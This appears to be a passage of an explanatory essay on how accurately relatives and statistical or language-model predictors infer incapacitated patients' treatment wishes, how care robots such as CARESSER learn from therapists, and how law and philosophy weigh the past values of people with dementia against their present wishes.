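Some of the 26 articles covered values instead of treatments, and in those, when relatives were wrong, they usually underestimated how much something mattered to the person. In a 2019 study of 228 pairs, relatives underestimated how much the person cared about who helped them, not being a burden and taking part in social activities. If a robot asked a son whether his mother would mind a machine feeding her, he might therefore underestimate how much she would mind.

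People who have lived together for years can still misjudge each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners said. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On 11 of the questions, people rated how important something was to their partner on a four-point scale. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the 11 and correctly judged whether it was important or unimportant on 8.6. They did worst at judging whether being able to choose where to die was important to their partner, which 42% got wrong.

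More than 80% of the participants thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who said "very well" scored only 0.66 points higher out of 11 than those who said they knew little. A partner's confidence is therefore only weak evidence that they are right.

### Right answers that need no knowledge of the patient

A surrogate can often predict a patient's choice correctly without knowing anything about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in an American emergency department, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and the relative or friend accompanying each one. They asked each pair to imagine that the patient had just had a severe stroke. The first scenario offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment.

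| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion says yes | 191 | 4 |
| Companion says no | 4 | 1 |

The two agreed in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. But 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the companions chose the drug, so most pairs would have agreed even if the companions had known nothing about the patients. Cohen's kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

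κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the pairs would agree if the companions' answers had nothing to do with the patients'. Both would say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs and no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%, which makes 95.1% together. Kappa is then

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The companions' 96% agreement was less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

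The table shows why. Only five patients refused the drug, and the companions identified one of them. Predicting that every patient would want the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the companions were, but would have had a kappa of 0. The companions also refused the drug on behalf of five patients, four of whom wanted it.

Five refusals are too few for a precise estimate. If the companions had identified two of the five instead of one, with the same number of refusals overall, kappa would have been 0.38. Bryant and colleagues consider kappa misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer, a problem known as the "kappa paradox", and prefer the AC1 statistic. For the same table, AC1 is 0.96 because chance agreement is about 5% under its formula, instead of 95% under kappa's.

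The 96% figure is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients would get what they wanted if their companions decided. But a robot that already knows what most people choose needs to find out whether this companion can tell when the patient wants something different from most people. The low kappa is a better guide to that, and the results for the other three scenarios are similar.

| The patient's choice | Companions agreed | Always guessing the commoner answer | Kappa |
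|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or nothing | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or an operation to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients to the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

In every scenario, always guessing the patients' more common answer would have been more accurate than asking the companions. The comparison is a little unfair to the companions, because finding the more common answer requires surveying patients first. The researchers also gave the companions the same scenarios in the same words and then asked how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice, so some companions may have said what they themselves would do. In the last scenario, the companions rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average but agreed with the patients about as often as a coin flip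 would have.

Results like these may be why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance. The 68% accuracy in the 2006 review is clearly better than a coin toss, but it may be no better than assuming the patient wants what most people want.

The Swiss couples show the same effect on a question that matters for robots that feed people. More than 90% of the participants rated being able to feed themselves as important or very important, yet 14.7% placed their partner on the wrong side of the scale. A robot that assumed everyone considers this important would have made fewer mistakes than one that asked each person's partner.

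### Why relatives get it wrong

One explanation is projection, in which surrogates assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. Projection can also look accurate. Suppose 80% of patients and 80% of relatives would want some treatment, and each relative answers for themselves. Even if the relatives' wishes were unrelated to the patients', they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The 2006 review reported the same figure, so its surrogates could have reached it by projecting, though the match doesn't prove that they did.

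*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) examined both people's decisions and their reasons. It asked 12 English couples, together for 41 years on average, to decide about a risky treatment for themselves and for each other. Without the treatment, the patient would die. With it, the chance of full recovery ranged from 90% down to 10%, and failure meant death, being bedbound or being unaware. On average, the lowest chance of recovery at which people accepted treatment was about 9 percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves.

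In the interviews afterwards, nearly everyone said they had tried to follow their partner's wishes. They departed from them for several reasons:

- **Projection.** One woman put down the same answers for her husband as for herself because she thought he felt the same way.
- **Risk.** Most people would rather die than live with very severe impairments, and knew that their partner agreed. But one person would take a 10% chance of recovery, another stopped at 50%, and a third wanted 80% or more. Someone can know exactly what their partner dreads and still misjudge the odds the partner would accept.
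- **The partner's good.** One man said he would overrule his wife if she had dementia and wanted doctors to keep on resuscitating her.
- **Their own wishes.** A woman admitted that she would accept worse odds for her husband than he would, because she did not want to lose him.

The first two are mistakes about what the partner wants. In the other two, the surrogate may know what the partner wants and choose something else. A robot that hears only "give him the treatment" cannot tell which has happened, so it should ask the relative both what he would choose and what the relative thinks he should have. Earlier experiments that Batteux and colleagues cite suggest that the two answers can differ. People chose more cautiously for others than for themselves, even when they predicted that the others had similar preferences.

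A small study of couples who volunteered to talk about death cannot show how common each reason is. A robot also cannot correct for these reasons by always assuming that relatives want too much treatment, because in the stroke study, companions turned down the standard trial for 34 of the 43 patients who wanted to join it.

### Whether talking beforehand helps

Researchers disagree about whether relatives predict patients' wishes more accurately when patients have told them beforehand what they want. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded from the 2006 review that neither these conversations nor letting patients choose their surrogate improves accuracy. Clayton and colleagues, however, count five articles in which planning ahead improved surrogates' predictions. In one, a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.9 times as high if the patient had talked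 to the surrogate about end-of-life care in detail. But pairs who talk about death may be closer to begin with, so such comparisons do not show that talking improved the predictions.

Randomised trials avoid that problem, and Bravo and colleagues describe five. The second involves advance directives, documents in which people set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

| Who took part | What they did | Effect on relatives' predictions |
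|---|---|---|
| 60 older women and their relatives | Discussed the women's values | No significant difference in 27 of 30 decisions |
| 80 patients in the discussion group | Completed an advance directive with the relative present and explained it | None |
| 184 veterans | Read a 52-page workbook and saw a social worker for 30 minutes | None for preferences or values, but better on personal beliefs (67% against 56%) |
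| Fewer than 30 pairs per group | Had one or two sessions together with a trained facilitator | Better, but possibly by chance |
| 171 pairs | Had two sessions together with a nurse | 84.5% right, against 50% and 58% in the other groups |

Clayton and colleagues say that listening to the patient made surrogates more accurate in the first of these trials, but Bravo and colleagues count that trial as a failure. Both readings are possible because there were 30 separate decisions to compare.

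Bravo and colleagues argue that the method explains the conflict. Filling in a form once did not help, and in the veterans' trial nobody arranged for the relatives to take part. In the two trials with better results, a professional guided both people through the conversation. This explanation is plausible but depends heavily on the last trial, where pairs discussed medical scenarios with the nurse and then answered a questionnaire about similar ones. The relatives may have remembered specific answers without understanding the patient any better. A 2016 trial by Bravo's team did not settle the matter either. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) cite it in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* as part of the evidence that conversations do not improve predictions.

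A relative's claim to have once talked with the person about the matter is therefore a weak reason for a robot to trust that relative more. A better reason would be that the relative can repeat what the person said and say when they said it.

### When outsiders underrate a life

A 2017 study in Clayton and colleagues' review found that surrogates were less accurate when they and the patient rated the quality of life in the imagined illness differently. Such differences are common between people who live with a disability and people who don't. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox in 1999, after finding that more than half of the people with serious disabilities in their study rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect otherwise.

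People with locked-in syndrome are an extreme case. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, though most can answer by moving their eyes, unlike the completely locked-in people in the previous section. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, asked members of a French association to rate their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people with usable answers, 47 (72%) said they were happy, with a median rating of +3. The other 18 were unhappy, with a median of −4.

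The researchers had invited 168 people, so the happy respondents were only 28% of those invited, and unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner or left the association. Still, the survey shows that dozens of people were content with a life that many outsiders would consider worse than death.

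Philosophers disagree about what to make of such contentment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. If a locked-in man says he no longer cares about walking, one could argue that he has only lowered his expectations, and that his answer shows how well he copes rather than how good his life is. This kind of doubt seems right in some cases. For example, few people would accept a woman's satisfaction with a violent marriage as evidence that the marriage is good for her.

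Elizabeth Barnes rejects the comparison in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that we can dismiss what disabled people say about their lives only if we have already decided that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would allow a majority to dismiss the happiness of any minority whose lives it would not choose. Disabled people also have evidence that outsiders lack. Someone paralysed at 40 has lived with and without paralysis, while an outsider has to imagine it and probably thinks mostly of what they would lose.

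Barnes has the better argument on whether a life is worth living, because the person living it has direct experience of it and an outsider does not. It is less clear that being content with a life should count as approval of everything in it. The man in the interview study who was happy with staff choosing his clothes would still rather have picked them himself. A robot can believe people who say their lives are good and still offer them options they have stopped asking for. If the man takes up the offer, he had not been asking because the option was not available. If he declines after trying it, there is little reason to think he is settling for less.

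We also can't infer which treatments a patient wants from whether they are happy. In the locked-in survey, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and that group must have included some of the people who described themselves as happy.

The paradox also changes what surrogate accuracy means. The patients in most of these studies were healthy enough to answer questions, so they too were imagining severe dementia or paralysis without having experienced it. A daughter who predicted her mother's answers perfectly would be reporting her mother's opinion of a condition her mother had not experienced.

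### Predicting wishes from other people's answers

If surrogates do no better than a fixed guess, a well-chosen rule might replace or assist them. Such help would often be useful because few people write an advance directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that existing directives often do not address the situation that arises. Shalowitz and colleagues built a simple rule from American opinion surveys. In one of these, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise.

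The researchers tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier surrogate studies, where it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and dealt with familiar situations such as comas. Many scenarios also used words like "unlikely" instead of numbers, so the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule to them. Still, the rule was about as accurate as surrogates who had often known the patient for decades, even though it used no information about the individual patient.

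The rule also reflects the views of the people surveyed, most of whom had presumably never been severely disabled. Locked-in people can reason, remember and communicate, so the rule predicts that they want resuscitation. It would have been wrong about more than half of the locked-in people in the French survey.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. It would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to people's attitudes, experiences and characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education. A doctor would enter a patient's details and receive a probability that the patient would want the treatment.

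Howard and colleagues asked 26 people in the United States who had recently made medical decisions for someone else what they thought of a statistical model that predicts a patient's wishes. Twenty-one supported using it if it made predictions more accurate. Some hoped it would give them a starting point or make them feel less alone with the decision. But 24 said the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it, and five feared that hospitals might use it to deny patients expensive care.

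The five opponents' reasons are less clear, because the article's abstract says all five based their decisions on what was best for the patient, while its main text attributes this view to only two. Several other participants thought the tool would help people who, unlike them, did not know the patient's wishes. Given how confident the Swiss couples were, some of these participants were probably wrong to think they knew.

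Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred a more accurate method over one that spared their families stress. Howard's team suggests that doctors could propose the treatment a statistical model predicts the patient would want, and give it unless the surrogate objects. Shalowitz and colleagues propose letting people state in advance whether they would rather rely on a relative or on the statistics.

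### Objections about autonomy and bias

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out a common objection to predictors of this kind, which is that a decision about a patient should reflect her own values, not the fact that 90% of women her age refuse a treatment. On this view, even a correct prediction would fail to respect her, because it would be correct for the wrong reason.

The objection is weaker when the alternative is a relative who projects his own wishes onto the patient, since those aren't her values either. It is stronger when someone knows her reasons. If her daughter remembers her saying that she never wanted to be on a ventilator again, a prediction based on her age should not outweigh that.

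Bias is a more practical worry. Suppose 90% of the people in a survey belong to a group in which 80% want a treatment, and the other 10% belong to a group in which only 30% want it. A predictor that recommends the treatment to everyone would be right 75% of the time, which is better than the surrogates in the 2006 review, but it would be wrong about most of the smaller group.

Including ethnicity would reduce these errors but create a different problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order telling doctors not to resuscitate them, which it attributes to historical mistrust and cultural differences. If a woman wants every possible treatment because she suspects that doctors will otherwise neglect her, the predictor could get her preference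 right, but its forecasts could still reflect an injustice. This resembles the dispute over adaptive preferences, and ignoring her stated wishes would be unlikely to make her trust doctors more.

### A model trained on one person's writing

To answer the objection about autonomy, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor in 2024. They would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records or interviews. The model should then predict what this person would choose, instead of what similar people choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* and say they have not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

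Some criticisms are technical. Language models can change their answers when someone rewords the question, and a model with little information about a patient could fall back on the majority views in its original training data. It would then be predicting what most people want, even though its answers looked personal. Earp and colleagues regard both as engineering problems that testing will have to resolve. Critics also doubt that social media posts, which people write for an audience, show what they really value. The researchers reply that people also try to make a good impression when they plan their care with a doctor, and that other material could replace the posts. To address privacy concerns, people could give permission in advance, and the model could run on a local computer.

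Other critics say that a language model cannot understand why a patient wants something. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors can use a correct prediction without knowing the reason, and that the model could offer one anyway. It might point to an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. Relatives could check that the email exists and what it was about, but this would not show whether the model had based its prediction on the email or found it afterwards to support the prediction.

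The nearest thing to a test so far used a different kind of model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor developed from the answers of 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing. Earp and colleagues report that it was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers describe as equal to or better than the typical accuracy of surrogates. Earp and colleagues also report that two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised proposal.

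That comparison uses surrogates who mostly answered different questions from the predictor, in other countries. Meier and colleagues studied couples from the same Swiss survey, and partners were right about 63% of the time on three treatment questions. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 72% of the time. An accuracy near 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a fixed guess would be on the same test. Earp and colleagues also cite a figure of about 85% for a language model that other researchers had personalised with interviews, but that figure was for general attitudes and values, not treatment choices.

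A good prediction of a patient's wishes would also have to affect the patient's care. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests whether four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, change their treatment recommendations when given a patient's values. Each model receives a medical case followed by either a sentence in which the patient states a value, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life, or a note that the patient has stated no preferences. The model then recommends a treatment, rates its aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and reports whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. The ratings are better evidence than these reports, because a model can report that it considered a value and still recommend the same treatment. The models are given the patient's values in this test, so even one that passed might fail to infer them from old emails.

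A patient who has already lost the ability to decide cannot confirm a prediction. Ballantyne and Style therefore suggest using the personalised model earlier, to fill in a draft advance directive that the person can correct while still able to. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion. The person would have to read the draft closely, and would still be imagining an illness they had not experienced. It is too late to do this for the woman with dementia who keeps her mouth shut. Her carers would have to weigh what her daughter remembers and what most people in her position want against how she reacts to the spoon.

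## A robot that learned the therapist's choices for people with dementia

A robot can also learn from a professional how to treat someone with dementia. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) built a socially assistive robot that coached people through memory and attention exercises. The robot learned from a therapist's behaviour, whereas in the study of people with paralysis, therapists reviewed the robot's rules.

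Twenty-two patients of a Barcelona memory clinic completed the study. Twelve had mild dementia and ten had mild cognitive impairment, a less severe loss of memory or thinking ability. Each had to choose five of 15 numbered tokens and put them in order, for example odd numbers from highest to lowest. After each move or long pause, the robot chose one of seven levels of help. At the lowest level, it told the patient to take a turn. At the levels in between, it offered encouragement, repeated the rule, or pointed to the row, area or token. At the highest level, it handed over the right token.

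The robot learned which level to choose in five steps:

1. The therapist rated from 0 to 5 how likely the patient was to do certain things, such as find the right token on the first attempt, and what help he would give.
2. He ran six sessions with the patient while a researcher recorded the help he gave.
3. Software combined the ratings and records into two probability models, one of the patient's moves and one of the therapist's help. The ratings covered situations that had not come up in the sessions.
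4. A simulator ran the two models together to produce many more sessions than any patient could sit through.
5. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward function from the simulated sessions, and the robot worked out which help would earn the most reward in each situation.

About a week later, the robot ran six sessions with the same patient. After each one, it updated both models:

new estimate = 0.4 · old estimate + 0.6 · frequency in the latest session

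For example, if the model expected a patient to find the right token 40% of the time and she managed 80%, the new estimate was 64%. The simulator also shifted towards less help if she was doing better than she had with the therapist, and towards more if she was doing worse.

The update weights recent sessions heavily. By the robot's sixth session, the original estimates directly contributed only about 1% (0.4^5). The therapist still had an indirect influence, because the robot's earlier choices had developed from his and the target was still each patient's average score with him.

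### Three meanings of success

The therapist watched the robot's sessions and rated how much he agreed with the help it chose to give. His average rating rose from 3.51 out of 5 in the first session to 4.77 in the last. The table compares the patients' results with each coach.

| | With the therapist | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per session | 11.55 | 9.42 |
| Variation between a patient's sessions (standard deviation) | 2.34 | 1.73 |
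| Mental demand, out of 10 | 5.15 | 6.27 |
| Overall workload, out of 10 | 4.48 | 4.83 |

The rising ratings are evidence of agreement with the therapist. The learning software did not use them, so the robot was not simply learning to raise its ratings. It also did not copy him exactly, pointing to a row, area or token 30% of the time, compared with his 38%. He may have approved of choices that he would not have made himself when tired. In an earlier observational study, a therapist showed fatigue and boredom after about two hours of these exercises. The ratings may also have risen because he got used to the robot, and the study can't rule this out because it had no comparison robot that never adapted. The same therapist provided the ratings in step 1, the demonstrations and the final assessment.

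Andriella and colleagues wanted patients' scores to stay steady because, according to a theory of learning, people learn best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard. But a patient who did equally badly in all six sessions would also have a steady score. Patients made fewer attempts with the robot, which left less room for variation. With the robot, the variation was 18% of the average number of attempts, compared with 20% with the therapist. Patients also always worked with the therapist before the robot. The researchers think practice is unlikely to have affected the results because patients would have forgotten the earlier sessions, but people with dementia can sometimes improve at a task without remembering that they practised it.

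Neither result shows what the patients wanted. The reward function depended on how much of the task remained, the number of attempts, the help given, and the patient's last move and reaction time. It included nothing about whether patients enjoyed the exercise, wanted more help or would rather stop, so the robot could not have learned any of this, however many sessions it ran. Most patients tried to talk to the robot, although they knew it couldn't understand them. The researchers had left out speech recognition because it works poorly with older people's voices.

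The patients rated their own workload, but the therapist decided how much each NASA-TLX scale should count. Equal weights would have reduced the gap in overall workload only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30 points. The researchers interpret the extra mental effort as a sign that the robot challenged patients appropriately, though some patients may have preferred something easier. Two of the 26 people who enrolled withdrew their consent, the clearest expression of a wish in the study, and the results exclude them.

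CARESSER is good evidence that a robot can learn from a few sessions to give help that one therapist approves of, but weak evidence that the help suits the patients' wishes. The evidence about wishes is weaker still because the study excluded people with severe apathy and those who lacked legal capacity.

### What staff and residents care about

A therapist's approval would be a reasonable substitute for a patient's if staff and residents wanted the same things. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 people connected with a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and take them there. The 23 were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

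Only carers and therapists raised efficiency, which was not among the 14 values that the researchers offered on cards. They were mainly talking about how the robot should receive its assignments, for example straight from the appointments calendar, rather than about hurrying the residents. Residents don't give the robot assignments, so they had little reason to think of efficiency themselves, and the difference between the groups reflects their jobs as much as their values.

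The groups differed more clearly about refusing therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to motivate a reluctant resident before it accepted a refusal. One therapist said staff always try at least twice. All the groups agreed that the resident has the final say, but therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of a refusal so that they could step in. A resident who refused the robot could therefore have to refuse a therapist as well. Two relatives thought the robot should have some polite authority, whereas residents associated respect with being able to make their own decisions.

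Five residents from one home can't represent residents in general, and a single resident's wishes also vary. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2024), in *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, drew on two field studies at a single facility. Several residents insisted they didn't need to talk to the robot, but wanted it to stay and chat when it came to their rooms. Another factor was medication, and one resident's mobility depended heavily on whether they had taken theirs recently. If such a resident refuses exercise at nine and agrees at eleven, the change may reflect the medication more than the resident's values.

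Residents' wishes can also conflict with the facility's rules, such as those about how staff enter a room. Stegner and colleagues point out that a carer who knows a resident well may bend such a rule, but a robot may have to follow it. A home that introduces a robot has to spell out arrangements that people had made without discussing them.

### Keeping both sides' reasons

Settling a disagreement by averaging each side's preference scores discards the reasons behind them. If a therapist gives exercise +1 out of worry about falls and a resident gives it −1 because of a sore knee, the average is 0, which reflects neither concern. Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, objects to merging values into a single number in this way, and gives an example of a conflict that robots must handle, in which a carer wants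 more exercise and a patient resists.

The alternative is gradual argumentation, which represents each reason as an argument with a base score between 0 and 1. Arguments can support or attack the options, or each other. If an option starts at 0.5, its final strength is

0.5 + 0.5 · E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive, and 0.5 − 0.5 · E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

where E is the total strength of the arguments for the option minus the total strength of those against it.

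*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tests older people for frailty. A carer wants to repeat any test that goes wrong, because the robot sometimes measures badly and people deserve a second chance. The patient is short of time and doesn't want to repeat tests. If every argument has a strength of 0.5, E for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and repeating scores higher than not repeating, by 0.6 to 0.4. Then the patient loses their balance, and the robot adds an argument about the risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6. E drops to −0.1, and not repeating now scores higher, by 0.505 to 0.495.

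One reason can also weaken another. If someone is available to watch for falls, the same formula reduces the strength of the argument about falling to 0.5 and produces a tie, and the robot could then ask for more information. The patient's lack of time still counts in full because having someone nearby doesn't change it, a distinction that a single average could not make.

However, the method favours people who can give many reasons. Suppose a therapist offers three arguments for exercise, each scored at 0.5, and a woman with dementia says only "no". If her refusal also scores 0.5, exercise wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Even if the robot gives her refusal the maximum score of 1, exercise still wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The designer would need a separate rule that a refusal is final to respect the nursing home's agreement that residents have the final say, and could use the arguments only to decide what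 to offer next.

The choice of arguments also matters. Civit and colleagues tried every possible combination of arguments in the frailty case. When the patient opposed repeating a test and the carer favoured it, the robot sided with the patient in 83% of the combinations. When they swapped sides, it sided with the patient in only 1.6%. The main reason for the difference is that the risk of falling always counts against repeating the test. These are percentages of possible combinations, so they don't show how often either result would occur in a clinic.

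The researchers also warn that giving carers' arguments higher base scores because of their expertise could reduce patients' autonomy. A related paper, *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, 2026), derives base scores from a person's own preferences among the arguments. The researchers plan to run studies with patients and give them a way to contest the robot's decisions, but have not yet done either.

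### Best interests, or will and preferences

Base scores can't determine whose reasons should prevail. The law has standards for this when someone may be unable to decide for herself. In many American states, a surrogate without clear instructions has to predict what the patient would choose, as described in the previous section. This is called a substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough to make one, the surrogate considers the patient's best interests.

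Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, staff must first assume that a person can make a decision, and help her to make it. She lacks capacity for a particular decision if, because of a problem with her mind or brain, she can't understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a choice. Others must then act in her best interests, considering her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision. The Act does not rank these against each other or against medical benefit. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the best-interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

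The committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects best-interests decisions for adults in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014). It argues that people should not lose the legal right to decide because they lack mental capacity, and that they should get support to make their own decisions. If nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but the committee's comments do not bind its courts.

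Suppose a woman walked several miles a day until she was 80, and often said she would rather ache than end up in a chair. She now has dementia, and whenever a robot comes to take her to the exercise group, she says no. If she has the capacity to make this decision, the Act lets her refuse, however unwise that seems. If she doesn't, her carers have to weigh her refusals against her old love of walking and the likely benefit to her health. They could reasonably decide to keep encouraging her.

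Under the committee's approach, the carers would first try to find out what she is refusing. They might ask at another time of day, show her the room or bring someone she trusts. If she clearly doesn't want to go, they should accept this, even if exercise would do her good. If it remains unclear, they should infer what she wants from everything they know about her. Preventing falls would then count in favour of exercise only as far as it matters to her, whereas under the Act it can count for its own sake.

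The two approaches may still lead to the same offer, such as a walk in the garden. The committee also doesn't explain what to do when a person's "will" and "preferences" conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler argued in 2019 that a person's will consists of her deeper and more lasting commitments, and should usually prevail over a passing preference. On his reading, the woman's will might be to keep walking, although her preference this morning is to stay in her chair.

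### Earlier values and present wishes

Philosophers were arguing about this conflict before either standard existed. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good in her own judgment. He argued that people with severe dementia can no longer form a view of their lives as a whole, but that their critical interests survive because they concern the whole life, including its last years. He concluded that respecting someone's autonomy means following the values she held when she could still shape her life by them.

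Dworkin's main example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and concluded that doctors should respect it. On his view, if the woman who used to walk did so only for pleasure, her past habit gives her carers no reason to encourage her once she stops enjoying it. But if she walked because independence was central to the life she wanted, they still have a reason to encourage her.

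Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and have no such overall plan. Those who do make plans can't know what living with dementia will be like, and by the time they find out, they may be unable to change their instructions. She wanted carers to consider the patient's current life, so that they would not follow an old document and withhold treatment that would benefit a contented Margo.

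Dresser's view could still justify some persuasion by carers when the woman refuses, but on the basis of her present and future experience rather than her past. A fall next month would hurt her whether or not she can imagine it today, and she may cheer up ten minutes into the class.

Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that both sides underestimate many people with dementia. On her account, valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values something thinks she is right to care about it, would consider it a loss to stop caring, and may feel proud or ashamed depending on how she lives up to it. She can do all this without remembering her life story. Dr B, one of Jaworska's examples, had Alzheimer's disease and dismissed the activities at his day centre as "filler", but he was proud to help with a psychologist's research. Someone like him still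 has his own values, even though he may need others to work out how to act on them.

Each view would have a carer or robot look for different evidence.

| View | Evidence to collect | What would justify encouraging her |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | What she said and wrote about walking, and what she gave up for it | Independence was central to the life she wanted |
| Dresser | Her pain, mood and sleep before, during and after exercise, and on days without it | She is usually content once the class has started |
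| Jaworska | The reasons, pride or embarrassment she shows now, on different days | She still cares about something that exercise would help her do |

The evidence that matters to Dworkin comes mostly from documents and relatives, and relatives are often wrong about what someone would want. A robot could record some of the evidence that matters to Dresser, although a quiet face might mean contentment or resignation. Jaworska's kind is the hardest to collect, because someone has to listen for reasons and notice whether they recur. A carer who wants a full exercise class may also mistakenly hear values in what the woman says. CARESSER would have gathered almost none of this evidence, because its questionnaire asked the therapist what patients could do and what help they needed, and its sensors tracked the tokens on the board.

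Jaworska's approach seems the best place to start for this woman, because it allows that she may have a reason for refusing. If her carers find no sign that she still values anything connected with exercise, the choice is between Dworkin's view and Dresser's. Dresser's is then more convincing for an activity that takes place several times a week and needs her cooperation, since following her old values could mean upsetting her at every session. Dworkin's is stronger for a single decision about medical treatment, which carers can carry out without a struggle.

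The robot could help find the reason. On some days it could invite her to the exercise group, and on others ask her to help deliver the post along the same corridor. If she regularly turns down the group but sets off with the post, she is probably refusing the group rather than the walk there.
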